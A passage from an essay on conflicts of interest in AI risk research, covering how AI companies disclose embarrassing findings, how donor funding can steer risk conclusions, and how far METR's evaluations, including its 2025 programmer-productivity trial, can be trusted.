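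A specific, embarrassing finding is better evidence of danger than a general warning, even a sincere one. OpenAI gained little by telling the public that it had overlooked warnings before the Hugging Face attack, and customers might reasonably have left as a result.

The people who pay for research on AI risk have interests too. Much of the money has come from a few wealthy donors who already took the danger seriously, including Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Both were early investors in Anthropic, so they also had a stake in an AI company's success. Their grants could favour alarming conclusions through industrial selection, because researchers who think the danger is exaggerated are less likely to apply, and a group that found little risk would struggle to justify more funding.

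METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it access and free use of their models (METR's *Featured Research*). That removes one conflict of interest, but METR still relies on donors who worry about AI. Its results have not always supported their fears. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, and opponents of short timelines have cited it ever since. Its November study of Anthropic suggested acceleration instead, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected to find much. A group that publishes both kinds of result deserves more weight than one whose findings always match its donors' fears, but readers still can't check the November figures without the evidence that Anthropic removed.
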